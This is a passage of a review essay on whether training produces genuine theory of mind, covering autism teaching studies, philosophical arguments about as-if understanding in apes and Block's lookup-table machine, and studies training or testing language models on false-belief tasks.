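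Wellman and colleagues used cardboard thought-bubbles instead. When Sally looked at her ball, she got a bubble with the ball in it, which went with her when she left the room. In later lessons, Anne moved the ball and Sally's bubble stayed the same. In the first study, six of the seven children then passed a new story about two bears and a marble, but none improved on the Smarties task. A second study, with ten children and more flexible teaching, had better results. Correct answers rose from 25 to 80 per cent on the bears story, from 40 to 80 per cent on the Smarties task, and from 20 to 60 per cent on a question about which of two dolls knew what was in a box.

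These gains are much broader than those in Swettenham's study, but this study had no untrained group. Children who guessed on the last question would also be right half the time. One child never got past lessons about objects that stay where they are, but still improved on three of the four tests. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from taking the tests twice.

Wellman and colleagues describe the thought bubbles as a prosthetic device that compensates for a difficulty without producing an ordinary theory of mind. This description may understate what the children learned. If a child can use an imagined bubble to work out where Sally will look, what a friend will expect to find in a tube and who knows what is in a box, the child has a mental model of belief, even if most children acquire theirs in another way.

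In the newest study, *Enhancing Theory of Mind in Children with Autism Through Computer-Assisted Instruction*, Pu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods by teaching two boys, aged six and seven, with thought-bubbles on a computer. The boys averaged over 90 per cent on each taught skill in the month after the lessons. They also answered questions about unexpected contents, though the lessons had covered only objects that change place.

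### Does it help outside the test?

Ozonoff and Miller asked parents and teachers to rate the boys' social skills before and after the course, and found no significant change. The teachers did not know which boys had attended. But the questionnaire had no questions about understanding other people's points of view, and one item was whether others liked the boy, which also depends on his classmates.

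Larger trials have not been much more encouraging. Fletcher-Watson, McConnell and colleagues (2014), in *Interventions based on the Theory of Mind cognitive model*, reviewed 22 randomised trials with 695 participants for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. Only four trials taught theory of mind itself. The others taught related skills, such as recognising emotions or sharing attention. In one of the four, by Sander Begeer and colleagues, trained children improved more than untrained ones on a theory-of-mind test, but not on their own reports of empathy or their parents' reports of social skills. Another of the four found no effect even on direct tests of theory of mind. Hadwin, Baron-Cohen and colleagues (1997), in *Does teaching theory of mind have an effect*, examined whether the teaching in Hadwin's study improved the children's conversation, and the review reports that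 it did not.

Fletcher-Watson and colleagues conclude that theory-of-mind skills can be taught but rarely carry over to new contexts. They rate the evidence on theory-of-mind ability as very low quality because the trials had weaknesses and conflicting results. A more recent review, *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention* (2025), suggests that training in theory of mind alone may carry over to everyday life less often than broader social programmes.

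| Study | Same kind of problem, new materials | Different kind of problem | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swettenham | All 8 autistic children passed | None passed | Not measured |
| Ozonoff and Miller | Average rose from 5.8 to 9.2 out of 13, both kinds combined | Included in the same score | No change in ratings |
| Hadwin and colleagues | Passed, and still did after two months | No gain on untaught topics | No gain in conversation |
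| Wellman and colleagues, second study | 25 to 80 per cent correct | 30 to 70 per cent correct | Not measured |
| Pu and colleagues | Over 90 per cent correct on average | Both boys improved | Parents reported improvement |

The parents in Pu's study reported that both boys now used phrases such as "I think" or "I want", and that one had fewer unexplained tantrums. But the parents knew about the lessons, and a boy who says "I want to play with blocks" is describing his own wishes, not someone else's beliefs.

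### No concept, or no time to use it?

Children who pass the tests but get little benefit from this in daily life may have learned a way to get the answer without any concept of belief. Or they may have gained the concept but be unable to use it quickly enough when several people are talking at once.

Swettenham's results favour the first explanation, at least for the children he taught. Tom's story did not require quick thinking, because the experimenter read it out and showed pictures, and the child only had to point to one. If the children had gained a general concept of belief and were merely slow to use it, some should have passed.

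The second explanation is more plausible for Ozonoff and Miller's boys, who could solve new and quite complicated stories. But the researchers thought they had probably taught the task and not the ability. It seemed to them that the boys could "hack out" an answer by applying rules and strategies but struggled to do this in conversation. This doesn't settle the matter, because working through a rule and using a newly learned concept are both slow. A better test would use unfamiliar kinds of problem, with and without a time limit. Boys who could solve them only without the limit would have learned something general that they could not yet use quickly.

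### Explanations can be taught too

One of the stories in Ozonoff and Miller's course was about three friends, A, B and C, who plan to go bowling. While A is away, B and C decide to see a film instead. B later tells A about the new plan, but C does not know this. C then goes to A's house and finds nobody in. The boys were asked where C would think A had gone. By the end of the course, most of them could explain that C had not seen B talk to A, so he could not know that A had heard about the film.

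It's hard to see how a boy could give this explanation without keeping track of who had been told what. But the trainers had taught the principle behind it and discussed similar stories over three sessions. The explanation shows that the boys could apply the principle when asked, which is more than reciting an answer, but it doesn't show that they would think of it on their own.

In other cases, children used the right words without the right idea. Ozonoff and Miller found that 11 per cent of the explanations in their tests used words such as "thinks" but got the content wrong. Three months after Swettenham's training, the autistic children who still passed the doll story could quote the computer's text without prompting, for example "Sally thinks her ball is in the red box where she left it". This is an excellent explanation of Sally's behaviour, yet none of the children retested could pass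 the Smarties task or the story about Tom.

Pu and colleagues' computer lessons had the boys say where a character would look, then trained them to explain why with a sentence about what the character believed or did not know. The tests then gave points for such sentences. In some stories the narrator had already said what the character believed, so a boy could earn the point by repeating it. Pu and colleagues argue that the boys' success reflects a change in the underlying concept, not rote answers. The boys' results on the questions about unexpected contents are some evidence for this, but their explanations add little.

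An explanation would be more informative if the child had to adapt it. A teacher could ask what Sally would do if she had looked through the window, or if Anne had told her about the basket. A child who had only memorised a sentence would probably repeat it, while one who understood why Sally was mistaken should change their answer.

### Wrong answers for other reasons

A child who understands belief may still fail a false-belief task, because the task also requires following a story, remembering two places and understanding a question about a third person. A child might also take "Where will Sally look for her ball?" as a request to help Sally find it, and say where it really is. Similarly, a child asked what Tom will wear might say a raincoat because that is the sensible thing to wear. If some of the autistic children understood belief but misunderstood such questions, training may only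 have taught them what one question meant.

Language can't easily explain all of Swettenham's results, since the three-year-olds had similar vocabularies and many of them passed new tasks after training. But children with similar vocabularies may differ in how well they follow grammar or guess what an adult wants to know. The photograph task is some evidence that the difficulty is specific to beliefs, because it also requires a child to follow a story and remember where something used to be. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an old photograph correctly shows where the ball was, whereas Sally is wrong about where it is now.

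The tests also cover only a small part of what people understand about minds. Luckett, Powell and colleagues, in *Do Children with Autism Who Pass False Belief Tasks Understand the Mind*, point out that most studies of autistic children use a narrow range of situations, commonly ones in which a person must see something to know about it. They ask about cases in which two people are exposed to exactly the same thing but interpret it differently. A child who has learned to ask who saw what could explain Sally's mistake, but would need another idea to explain why these two people disagree.

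## Whether understanding differs from behaving as if one understood

Suppose a teaching programme worked far better than any of these, and an autistic boy who used to fail every false-belief task now passes them all, explains his answers in his own words, changes the explanation when the story changes, and keeps up with several friends talking at once. A sceptic might still suspect as-if performance, meaning behaviour that matches what understanding would produce but comes from something else. The sceptic would then have to say what the boy lacks, and perhaps he lacks nothing if nothing he ever did could reveal a gap.

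The suspicion that a subject only behaves as if it understood makes more sense when it has behaved that way in just one kind of test. Someone who thinks understanding is nothing more than behaviour can still doubt that Povinelli's trained chimpanzees understood seeing, because they begged from the wrong person when the test changed. The philosophical dispute is about subjects that would behave as if they understood in every situation.

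### Talk about minds as learned behaviour

William Baum compared Premack and Woodruff's question, whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, to asking whether it has a soul, and he wanted psychologists to stop asking it about people too. In his reply to Heyes, he argues that children learn to say that someone "sees" or "wants" a thing when certain cues are present, because the people around them reward such talk. On his view, this talk is more behaviour for psychologists to explain, and it gives them no reason to think that the words name the causes of behaviour. He compares the words to "sunrise", which does not help explain how the solar system moves.

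Baum also imagines research on the soul. Experimenters could agree that a chimpanzee has a soul if it learns to comfort a companion in distress, or to genuflect before a statue of Jesus. If the animals failed, other researchers could blame the method and ask for better training. Agreeing on a test for souls would not show that souls exist, even though the research would look like science. In Baum's view, Heyes's goggles experiment could reveal at most which cues prompt people trained in cognitive psychology to talk about theory of mind.

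Heyes answers as a functionalist. She takes mental states to be theoretical entities that researchers identify by their relations to what an individual senses, what it does and its other mental states. On this view, researchers can infer a concept of seeing from its effects, much as geneticists inferred genes before anyone knew what they were made of. She admits that neither she nor Baum had argued for their starting points, and that both were to some degree "restating dogma".

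Baum is right that a word can be useful without naming a cause, but his account explains differences between learners less easily. After the same computer lessons, most of the three-year-olds in Swettenham's study passed a new kind of test and none of the autistic children did. Baum could attribute this to what the children had been rewarded for before the study. But nobody had recorded that, and any result can be explained by appealing to unrecorded rewards.

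### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is less drastic, because he keeps beliefs and desires. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent and asking what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can predict that it will protect its queen by assuming it wants to win. If this method reliably predicts a wide variety of something's behaviour, Dennett holds that the thing has beliefs and that it makes no sense to ask whether they are genuine.

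An observer can also take this stance towards an ape dealing with another ape. If the best way to predict what Al will do is to assume he believes that Bert sees the predator, then on Dennett's view Al does believe it. On the same view, if the third ape would act as Al does in every situation either could meet, it has the same belief, and Heyes's contrast between them disappears.

Dennett's best argument is that the intentional stance picks out something real that a more detailed description would leave out. A physiologist might predict every muscle movement of an ape sneaking round a wall and never notice that the ape would have sneaked round a bush for the same reason. People also attribute beliefs to one another without knowing anything about each other's brains, and few would stop doing so if the brain turned out to work in an unexpected way.

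Dennett's standard is hard for a trained animal to meet. If an ape begs correctly in front of screens but wrongly elsewhere, its behaviour is easier to predict from a cue rule, so Dennett has no reason to credit it with an idea of seeing. One good experiment is also unlikely to be enough, a point for which Andrew Whiten cites Dennett.

Povinelli, citing Dennett, accepts that animals act *as if* they had ideas about minds. He objects when researchers conclude from this that such ideas help cause the behaviour. Halina has called his position second-order behaviourism, because it treats the chimpanzee as a behaviourist about other animals. Povinelli answers that behaviourists deny that explaining behaviour requires mental states, whereas he thinks nobody can explain a chimpanzee's behaviour without them. In his view, chimpanzees have a rich mental life but no theory, behaviourist or otherwise,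 about the mental lives of others.

### A machine that looks up every answer

Povinelli's distinction matters only if two individuals could behave alike and still differ in an important way. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that they could. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms and tries to tell which is which. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* describes the test as an influential attempt to define intelligence.

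Block's machine passes a conversation test by looking up each reply. Its programmers list every possible one-hour conversation, keep those in which the machine's side makes sense, and store them. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and sends the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and sends the line after that. It repeats this for the full hour.

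Block imagines a machine that converses as sensibly as a person by looking up each reply in a table that people filled in beforehand. He concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, because those people did all the thinking. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a view Block calls psychologism.

Nobody could build such a machine. Even if the judge made only 20 remarks, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, the table would need replies for 10^60 different sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Block replied that his argument "requires only that the machine be logically possible, not that it be feasible" (quoted in the lecture notes *The Mind as Computer 1*).

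A system could in principle pass a test of fixed length by looking up every answer in a stored table. That possibility is enough to refute the claim that intelligence simply *means* the ability to give sensible answers in such a test, but it isn't evidence about any actual ape or child. An animal with a limited memory that copes with a huge variety of situations can't be looking each one up, so wide success is evidence against a stored table. It is much weaker evidence against a cue rule, which needs very little memory.

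The lecture notes also suggest that any finite imitation would eventually break down in a revealing way, for instance if the judge kept typing into the second hour. Block's programmers could make the table longer, but some conversation would always be too long for it. A defender of Dennett could therefore say that the machine differs from a person in its potential behaviour. This is a fair reply to a table that covers one hour, but a much weaker one to a table that covers a whole lifetime, since people eventually stop talking too.

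The argument also relies on readers agreeing that the machine is stupid. Block describes a similar case in which a man's best friend turns out to have a crowd of tiny people in his head who run his body between them. Some philosophers, he says, would still consider the friend intelligent, because they think inner differences that never affect actual or potential behaviour are irrelevant. Block meant the table to prevent this reply. The reply probably sounds more reasonable for the friend than for the machine because the tiny people have to work out what he will say, whereas the machine works out nothing.

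Even readers who agree with Block about the table have to decide which inner processes are good enough for understanding. Unlike the table, the third ape notices where Bert's eyes are, remembers what animals in his position have done, and draws a conclusion. Block's argument shows that the inner process matters, but not that the ape's process is inadequate.

### Sixteen links or eight

In his reply to Heyes, Whiten uses his idea of an intervening variable to set a standard for the process behind an ape's responses, one that researchers can test through behaviour. On this view, if a single variable links the many cues indicating that someone can see to the many ways the ape might respond, the ape has a concept of seeing.

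An ape might learn four signs that a person can't see something: her back is to it, her eyes are closed, a screen is in the way, or it lies in the dark. The ape might respond in four ways: stealing her food, playing with a forbidden toy, calling out instead of gesturing, or warning her about a snake. Linking each sign directly to each response takes 4 × 4 = 16 links. If every sign is instead linked to a single variable representing whether she can see, and that variable is linked to every response, the ape needs only 4 + 4 = 8.

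The difference in numbers leads to a difference in behaviour when the ape learns something new, for example that it can steal food from a person with a bag over her head.

| | Separate links | One variable |
|---|---|---|
| Links before the bag | 16 | 8 |
| Links after learning to steal from the person with the bag | 17 | 9 |
| Other responses to the bag that need no further learning | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
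| Links needed for all five signs and four responses | 20 | 9 |

The ape with separate links has learned only that it can steal from someone with a bag over her head, so it has no reason yet to warn her about the snake, whereas the ape with one variable warns her at once. The ape with one variable should also generalise new responses. If it discovers that it can swap a person's banana for a smaller one while her back is turned, it should also try this when her eyes are closed.

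Whiten thinks Heyes's method of triangulation is too narrow because it varies only the signs. An ape might have a couple of rules that lead from various signs to one response, such as choosing a cup, so he thinks experimenters need to vary the responses too. His example is a study by Wimmer and Perner (1983), in which a boy called Maxi had a false belief and could use it either to deceive his sibling or to help his grandfather. Swettenham's story about Tom and his raincoat partly tested this variation in responses, and the autistic children's failure suggests that they had no variable they could use beyond the story about Sally.

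A single variable could also help the ape itself. The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015) outlines the philosopher's proposal to apply model selection to the chimpanzee's own mental models. Model selection is a set of statistical methods for choosing between models. Many of these methods penalise models with more adjustable parts, because such models can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict badly. If the ape had 160 relevant experiences spread evenly over the sixteen combinations, it would have ten from which to learn each link. With one variable, it could learn about each sign from 40. The ape could then learn faster and make fewer mistakes, provided that the four signs work alike.

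### What the variable stands for

Povinelli can accept all of this, because the variable might stand for a behavioural abstraction such as "not oriented towards the food". Povinelli and Vonk argue that calling the abstraction a mental state adds nothing to the explanation. Andrews reports in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the psychologist Josep Call had made a related point. Experiments on concepts such as "same" and "different" already show that chimpanzees use categories to organise their behaviour, but whether any of these categories are psychological remains in dispute.

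The reply is good, but the choice of signs can make it harder to sustain. The turned back, the closed eyes and the screen all break the line of gaze, but in darkness a person's open eyes can still point straight at something she can't see. An ape that treated darkness like the other three signs would need a variable broader than "no line of gaze". Povinelli could suggest "no line of gaze to something well lit", but he might have to add another condition after the next experiment. With enough conditions, the variable would apply in exactly the cases where someone can't see. It is hard to say at what point, if any, the variable would start to be about seeing.

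The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, thinks that the whole dispute depends on this question and that neither side has answered it. His example is a person who recognises cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. Someone could fool this person by dressing a horse in a cow costume, playing moos through a hidden loudspeaker and spreading manure nearby. The person's idea of a cow therefore matches these cues more reliably than it matches cows, yet nobody concludes that people have no concept of a cow and think only about how cows look, sound and smell.

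A philosopher who wants to say that people think about cows needs a theory of how an idea can be about a thing rather than about the evidence for it. Buckner argues that sceptics who doubt that apes understand seeing need such a theory too. If they demand that an ape's idea match seeing better than it matches the signs of seeing, hardly any human concept would pass the same test.

Teleosemantics, a popular family of theories, explains representation in terms of function. The line of gaze matters to a chimpanzee only because it indicates what others see. If chimpanzees had always been blind and found food with their hands, nobody would have had a reason to track where their eyes pointed. On some of these theories, even a simple, inflexible gaze detector could represent seeing, because it is useful only as an indicator of what others see.

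This settles the dispute about the word "represent" very easily, since Al and the third ape might both now count as representing that Bert sees the predator. But Al still infers a further fact about Bert and the third ape does not, and Heyes wanted to know which of them a real chimpanzee resembles. Buckner expects sceptics to be disappointed, and compares them to a diner who orders lobster and gets a squashed roach that the waiter suggests calling "lobster".

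Buckner's own proposal is more demanding. He adapts the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea of examining how a representation changes through learning. An ape that relies on certain signs of what others see will sometimes make mistakes. If it notices them and learns better signs, and if its revisions move towards a more accurate idea of what others see, then its representation is about seeing. The ape need not master every sign, and understanding has no sharp starting point. Buckner adds that people are imperfect too. In a study by Landy and Goldstone, even undergraduates who did well in algebra let the spacing between symbols affect their judgement of whether an equation was valid.

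A sceptic can reply that the ape's revisions might be moving towards the line of gaze instead. Buckner answers that a chimpanzee has no need to track the line of gaze for its own sake. A subordinate wants to avoid a beating, and the dominant attacks because of what it sees. He grants that this argument doesn't work everywhere. Povinelli, for example, thinks chimpanzees choose stone tools by the effort of lifting them, not by an idea of weight. An animal has good reason to care about effort in itself, so Buckner can't dismiss it as a mere sign of weight.

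The appeal to needs is less conclusive than Buckner suggests, even for seeing. The subordinate most needs to predict whether the dominant will attack. That depends partly on whether the dominant sees the food, but also on its hunger and temper. A chimpanzee that kept improving its predictions might learn very well when dominants fight for food without singling out what they see. It would be more likely to single out seeing if the idea of seeing also helped it in situations that had nothing to do with fighting, which leads back to Whiten's test.

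### The theoretician's dilemma

Halina's comparison with Hempel draws on what Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. In this dilemma, a theoretical term such as "electron" is useless if it fails to connect observations and unnecessary if it succeeds, because a law linking the observations directly could replace it.

Halina (2013), in *The Role of Visual Perspective Taking in Great Ape Social Cognition*, tests the parallel for apes on one of the experiments Lurz designed to tell mind-reading from behaviour-reading. A subordinate ape learns that one transparent barrier makes things look larger and another makes them look smaller. It then competes for two bananas of equal size with a rival that has never encountered the barriers and has to look through them. If the subordinate can read minds, it should expect the rival to go for the banana that looks larger to the rival.

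Halina shows how a behaviour-reader could make the same prediction. When the subordinate first encountered the barriers, it was ready to treat them as ordinary glass and go for whichever item behind them looked larger. It can remember this and expect a rival new to the barriers to do the same, without considering how anything looks to the rival. Buckner raises a similar objection to Lurz's version with coloured barriers, in which a yellow banana looks like an inedible orange one. Halina finds it hard to imagine any experiment that would avoid this problem.

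Hempel answered that scientists should keep a term they could do without if it serves the aims of research, for instance by leading them to new findings. Halina recommends the same for mind-reading. The hypothesis that chimpanzees know what others see led researchers to predictions about gestures, gaze following and stealing, whereas sceptics tended to propose a behaviour rule only after seeing the results. This criticism applies to rules made by Lurz's recipe but not to Povinelli's ordered rules, which predicted a mistake before the chimpanzees made it.

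Hempel gives scientists good advice about whether to use the word "electron", which is a choice they can make. But whether an ape has an idea of seeing is a fact about the ape, and it doesn't depend on how convenient researchers find it to say so. Successful predictions are evidence that the ape has the idea only if they would have been less likely to succeed if the ape lacked it.

### What researchers could still test

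In *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004), Povinelli and Vonk point out that nobody knows the range of behaviour an ape could produce by reasoning about behaviour alone. All sides therefore have reason to find the limits of an ape's abilities, but they would look for different things.

Baum would expect a subject's reward history to explain which new cues it responds to, but researchers could check this only in animals whose histories they had controlled. Dennett would ask whether assuming that an ape has an idea of seeing predicts its choices in new situations better than any cue rule does. If it did so reliably and across many situations, he would see no further question about whether the ape really has that idea.

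Someone who agrees with Block does need to ask how an ape makes its choices, because two apes might make the same choices in different ways. The psychologist Stephen Walker, in another reply to Heyes, suggests measuring brain activity. He mentions cells in a macaque's brain that fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it watches someone else do so. Walker does not take this as evidence that macaques copy others as people do, but he thinks that finding similar activity in apes and children during the same task would provide evidence that behavioural tests cannot. Researchers would first have to know which activity in people goes with thinking about what someone sees, rather than with following where their eyes point. They can at least inspect and alter a language model's internal states directly.

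Andrews argues that experimenters should stop testing apes' predictions, because people often predict behaviour without thinking about beliefs. Someone who hears that a family is pious, for example, will expect a prayer before dinner without considering what the family members think. In her view, people attribute mental states mainly to explain behaviour, so experimenters should have somebody act strangely and see whether chimpanzees look for the reason. An ape that only expected certain behaviour to follow certain cues might be surprised, but would have less reason to investigate.

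Whiten's view leads to tests of whether learning spreads across both signs and responses, and Buckner's leads to tests of whether an ape can revise its signs. An experimenter could make the food in a rival's line of gaze the only safe food, or introduce a blind rival. An ape with one idea of seeing should need to learn only once that a blind rival's eyes no longer matter, and then ignore them in every situation, whereas an ape with separate rules would have to unlearn them one by one. However, an ape with a single variable for the line of gaze might adjust as fast as the ape with an idea of seeing.

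Buckner also proposes a contest on a ramp. The subordinate can see the barriers only from one position and the food only from another, and it can't see the dominant's eyes from either. To choose the safe piece of food, it has to combine the two views. An ape that succeeded could not simply have perceived a line of gaze, because the whole line was never in view. It might still have worked out where the line would run, as an architect does when placing a window.

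## Language models trained on theory-of-mind tasks

With a language model, researchers can at least keep an exact record of the last stage of training. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Its developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it questions with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, often after writing out some reasoning, and a reward for each correct answer makes similar answers more likely. Reinforcement learning resembles Povinelli's use of fruit as a reward, and it leaves the same doubt about what the subject has learned.

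### Seven mixes of training questions

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters, on questions from three existing datasets. Hi-ToM consists of stories assembled from templates, in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the ball is, a second-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on up to the fourth order. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what others say. ExploreToM contains stories generated to be hard for language models. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of the three datasets, using 900 questions from each dataset in the combination.

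The researchers kept other questions for testing. Some came from OpenToM, a dataset they never used for training, which has longer stories and questions about where characters think an object is and what follows from that. Two further FANToM tasks used the same kind of conversation as the training, but the model had to list everyone who knew a certain fact.

Accuracy rose sharply on the datasets used for training, from 27 to 91.5 per cent on FANToM, from 44.4 to 82.9 on Hi-ToM, and from 57.5 to 85.1 on ExploreToM. Guessing between FANToM's two answers should give about 50 per cent, so the untrained model probably tended to pick the wrong one, and part of the FANToM gain may come from losing that tendency. On OpenToM, the untrained model scored 59.2 per cent when asked to reason step by step, and the seven trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8. On the FANToM lists, the untrained model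 scored 43 per cent and the trained versions between 40.9 and 45.9.

The result on the lists is much like Swettenham's with the autistic children. If the model had learned to keep track of who had missed what, it should have been better at listing the people who knew. A list is harder, because the model has to get every person right, but better tracking should still have produced some improvement.

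Sarangi and Salam's best evidence about what the model had learned comes from Hi-ToM. They trained further versions of the model on questions of particular orders, with the following results in per cent.

| Orders used in training | First-order test | Second-order test | Third-order test | Fourth-order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
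| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model mostly does worse as the questions get more complicated. After training on the first three orders of nested belief, it does best on the fourth, which it was not trained on. Someone who had learned to work out nested beliefs would be unlikely to find four levels easier than one, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model was using some regularity in the templates.

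Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found such a regularity in Hi-ToM. Suppose the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. One can ignore Emma and Jack and name the place where the beans were when Nathan left. This cue rule gives the right answer to 95 per cent of all questions and 99 per cent of third- and fourth-order questions. It works if Nathan leaves first, because he doesn't know what the others see later. But it fails if Emma leaves first and Nathan watches someone move the beans, because he then knows that she missed it. Since the rule is right so often, stories of that type must be rare in Hi-ToM.

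The rule can't be the whole explanation, though. On first-order questions, following it amounts to reasoning correctly about a false belief, so a model that did so would do well. But the version that Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions got just 35 per cent of first-order questions right, so it must have learned something else.

### Why other studies found gains

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, had already reported much better results from the same kind of training. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5, with half a billion to seven billion parameters, on 3,200 questions in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Even the smallest improved its score from 23.8 to 85.8 per cent on fourth-order questions, a type it had not been trained on. The standard seven-billion-parameter version also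 improved from 54.7 to 74 per cent on ToMi, an older set of stories like the one about Sally and Anne.

The two studies' results agree where their tests overlap. Lu's two largest models reached 82.8 and 94.5 per cent on fourth-order questions, and Sarangi and Salam's reached 94.2. But most of Lu's test questions came from the same sources as the training questions. ToMi was the only new set, and its stories are also about people who move objects while others are away. Lu and colleagues measured near transfer, in the terms used for the autistic children, while Sarangi and Salam measured far transfer.

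Lu and colleagues suspect that models can pass these tests with rules that suit the way the stories are built, and they did not claim to have produced a theory of mind. Supervised fine-tuning, which gave the models only the answers, worked about as well as reinforcement learning. The largest models wrote out sensible accounts of who believed what, but the smaller ones nearly stopped writing out their reasoning. One model's responses became 88 per cent shorter while its accuracy on Hi-ToM almost doubled. However, a model can work something out without writing it down, so the short responses don't prove that this model had stopped tracking beliefs.

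Zhong and colleagues checked eight sets of questions for shortcuts. They asked a language model to propose simple rules and turned each rule into a program. They flagged a set if any rule scored at least 20 percentage points above both guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also looked for giveaway patterns in the wording. Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi failed the check, while OpenToM passed. The sets that failed include every set on which Lu's group or Sarangi and Salam had trained their models.

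Zhong and colleagues then trained models themselves. Their results appear in the table under those of Sarangi and Salam (first row) and Lu and colleagues (second row). All the figures are percentages from experiments that trained seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning. ToMATO is a set of questions about what people in conversations believe, want and feel.

| Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
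|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixes of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM | OpenToM | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 |
| Hi-ToM style and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7 | 74.0 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 71.0 |

Training on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, made the model worse at Hi-ToM, while training on OpenToM made it somewhat better on two other datasets. These gains were small compared with the improvement on OpenToM, from 46.4 to 89.1 per cent, and the larger gain was on a dataset that had failed the check for shortcuts. A dataset that passes the check may still have shortcuts that nobody found.

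Two other results are more encouraging. After training on first-order OpenToM questions alone, the model answered 74.3 per cent of the second-order questions correctly, up from 45.7. Zhong and colleagues also made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". These edits reduced the reinforcement-trained model's accuracy from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent, and that of a model trained on the answers alone from 83.1 to 66 per cent. The reinforcement-trained model had apparently learned something broader than a rule for one type of story, though well short of a general ability. Sarangi and Salam's negative conclusion therefore seems right for models trained on their three sets, but too strong for small models in general.

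*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model may correctly infer what a character believes but not use that belief to predict what the character will do. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to state short if-then rules linking what people perceive to how they act. Across four sets of questions, this worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or free-form reasoning. Rules from models with at least three billion parameters also improved the answers of a separate model, GPT-4o-mini.

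The method resembles Ozonoff and Miller's lessons, in which autistic boys learned the principle that people know only what they have seen or heard about. If a rule also helps a different model, it is probably more than a quirk of the first one. But a skilled behaviour-reader would also have a good rule for predicting what people do from what they have perceived, so the improvement does not show that either model represents beliefs.

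### Altered tests, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

Most of the public argument has been about models that nobody had deliberately trained on these tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) traces the argument to Michal Kosinski, who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on forty new false-belief tasks written by a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony.

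Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 with small alterations to the classic tasks. In one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which passed the original, often failed versions like this, and Ullman concluded that such models probably lacked a theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what followed from details such as a transparent bag. They took this to mean that the models lacked knowledge of the world rather than the ability to represent beliefs. They may be right, but inferring that someone can see the popcorn because the bag is transparent is a large part of understanding seeing, and the added sentence supplies that inference.

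In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested models newer than GPT-3.5 that write out reasoning before they answer: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Ullman's alterations had been public for years, so they wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, toys lie in a see-through box labelled "nike shoes". Claude, GPT-5 and R1 answered both questions about it correctly, and Grok-3-mini lost half a mark on one of them. On four of the other stories, the models made only occasional mistakes. Claude's scores add up to 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. Without reasoning, it said that a man who had just put toys in a box and labelled it falsely would believe the label, then corrected itself when asked why.

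The models did much worse on the remaining two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower on the suitcase, but every model answered that he would look on the chest. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 got even half marks.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the scene to answer correctly. Their see-through box fits this suggestion, since that story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while the aquarium story leaves the reader to infer this. Alternatively, the models may have recognised a familiar plot. Claude's summary of its reasoning about the chest called the story a "classic false belief task". The stories are also not entirely clear, because they end with the statement that Adu doesn't know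 what happened while he was away, and he might well walk towards the chest before noticing the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues gave the stories only to models, so nobody knows how many people would give the intended answer.

Scores from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues show why a high score on false beliefs is not enough to show understanding. One test included both stories in which a character did not see an object being moved and stories in which the character did. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 per cent of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36 per cent of the true-belief ones. On its highest setting, o3-mini scored 99.5 and 28.5 per cent. A system that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 100 per cent on false beliefs and 0 on true ones. Swettenham's autistic children passed true-belief control rounds, so they did better on these than two of the strongest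 models of early 2025.

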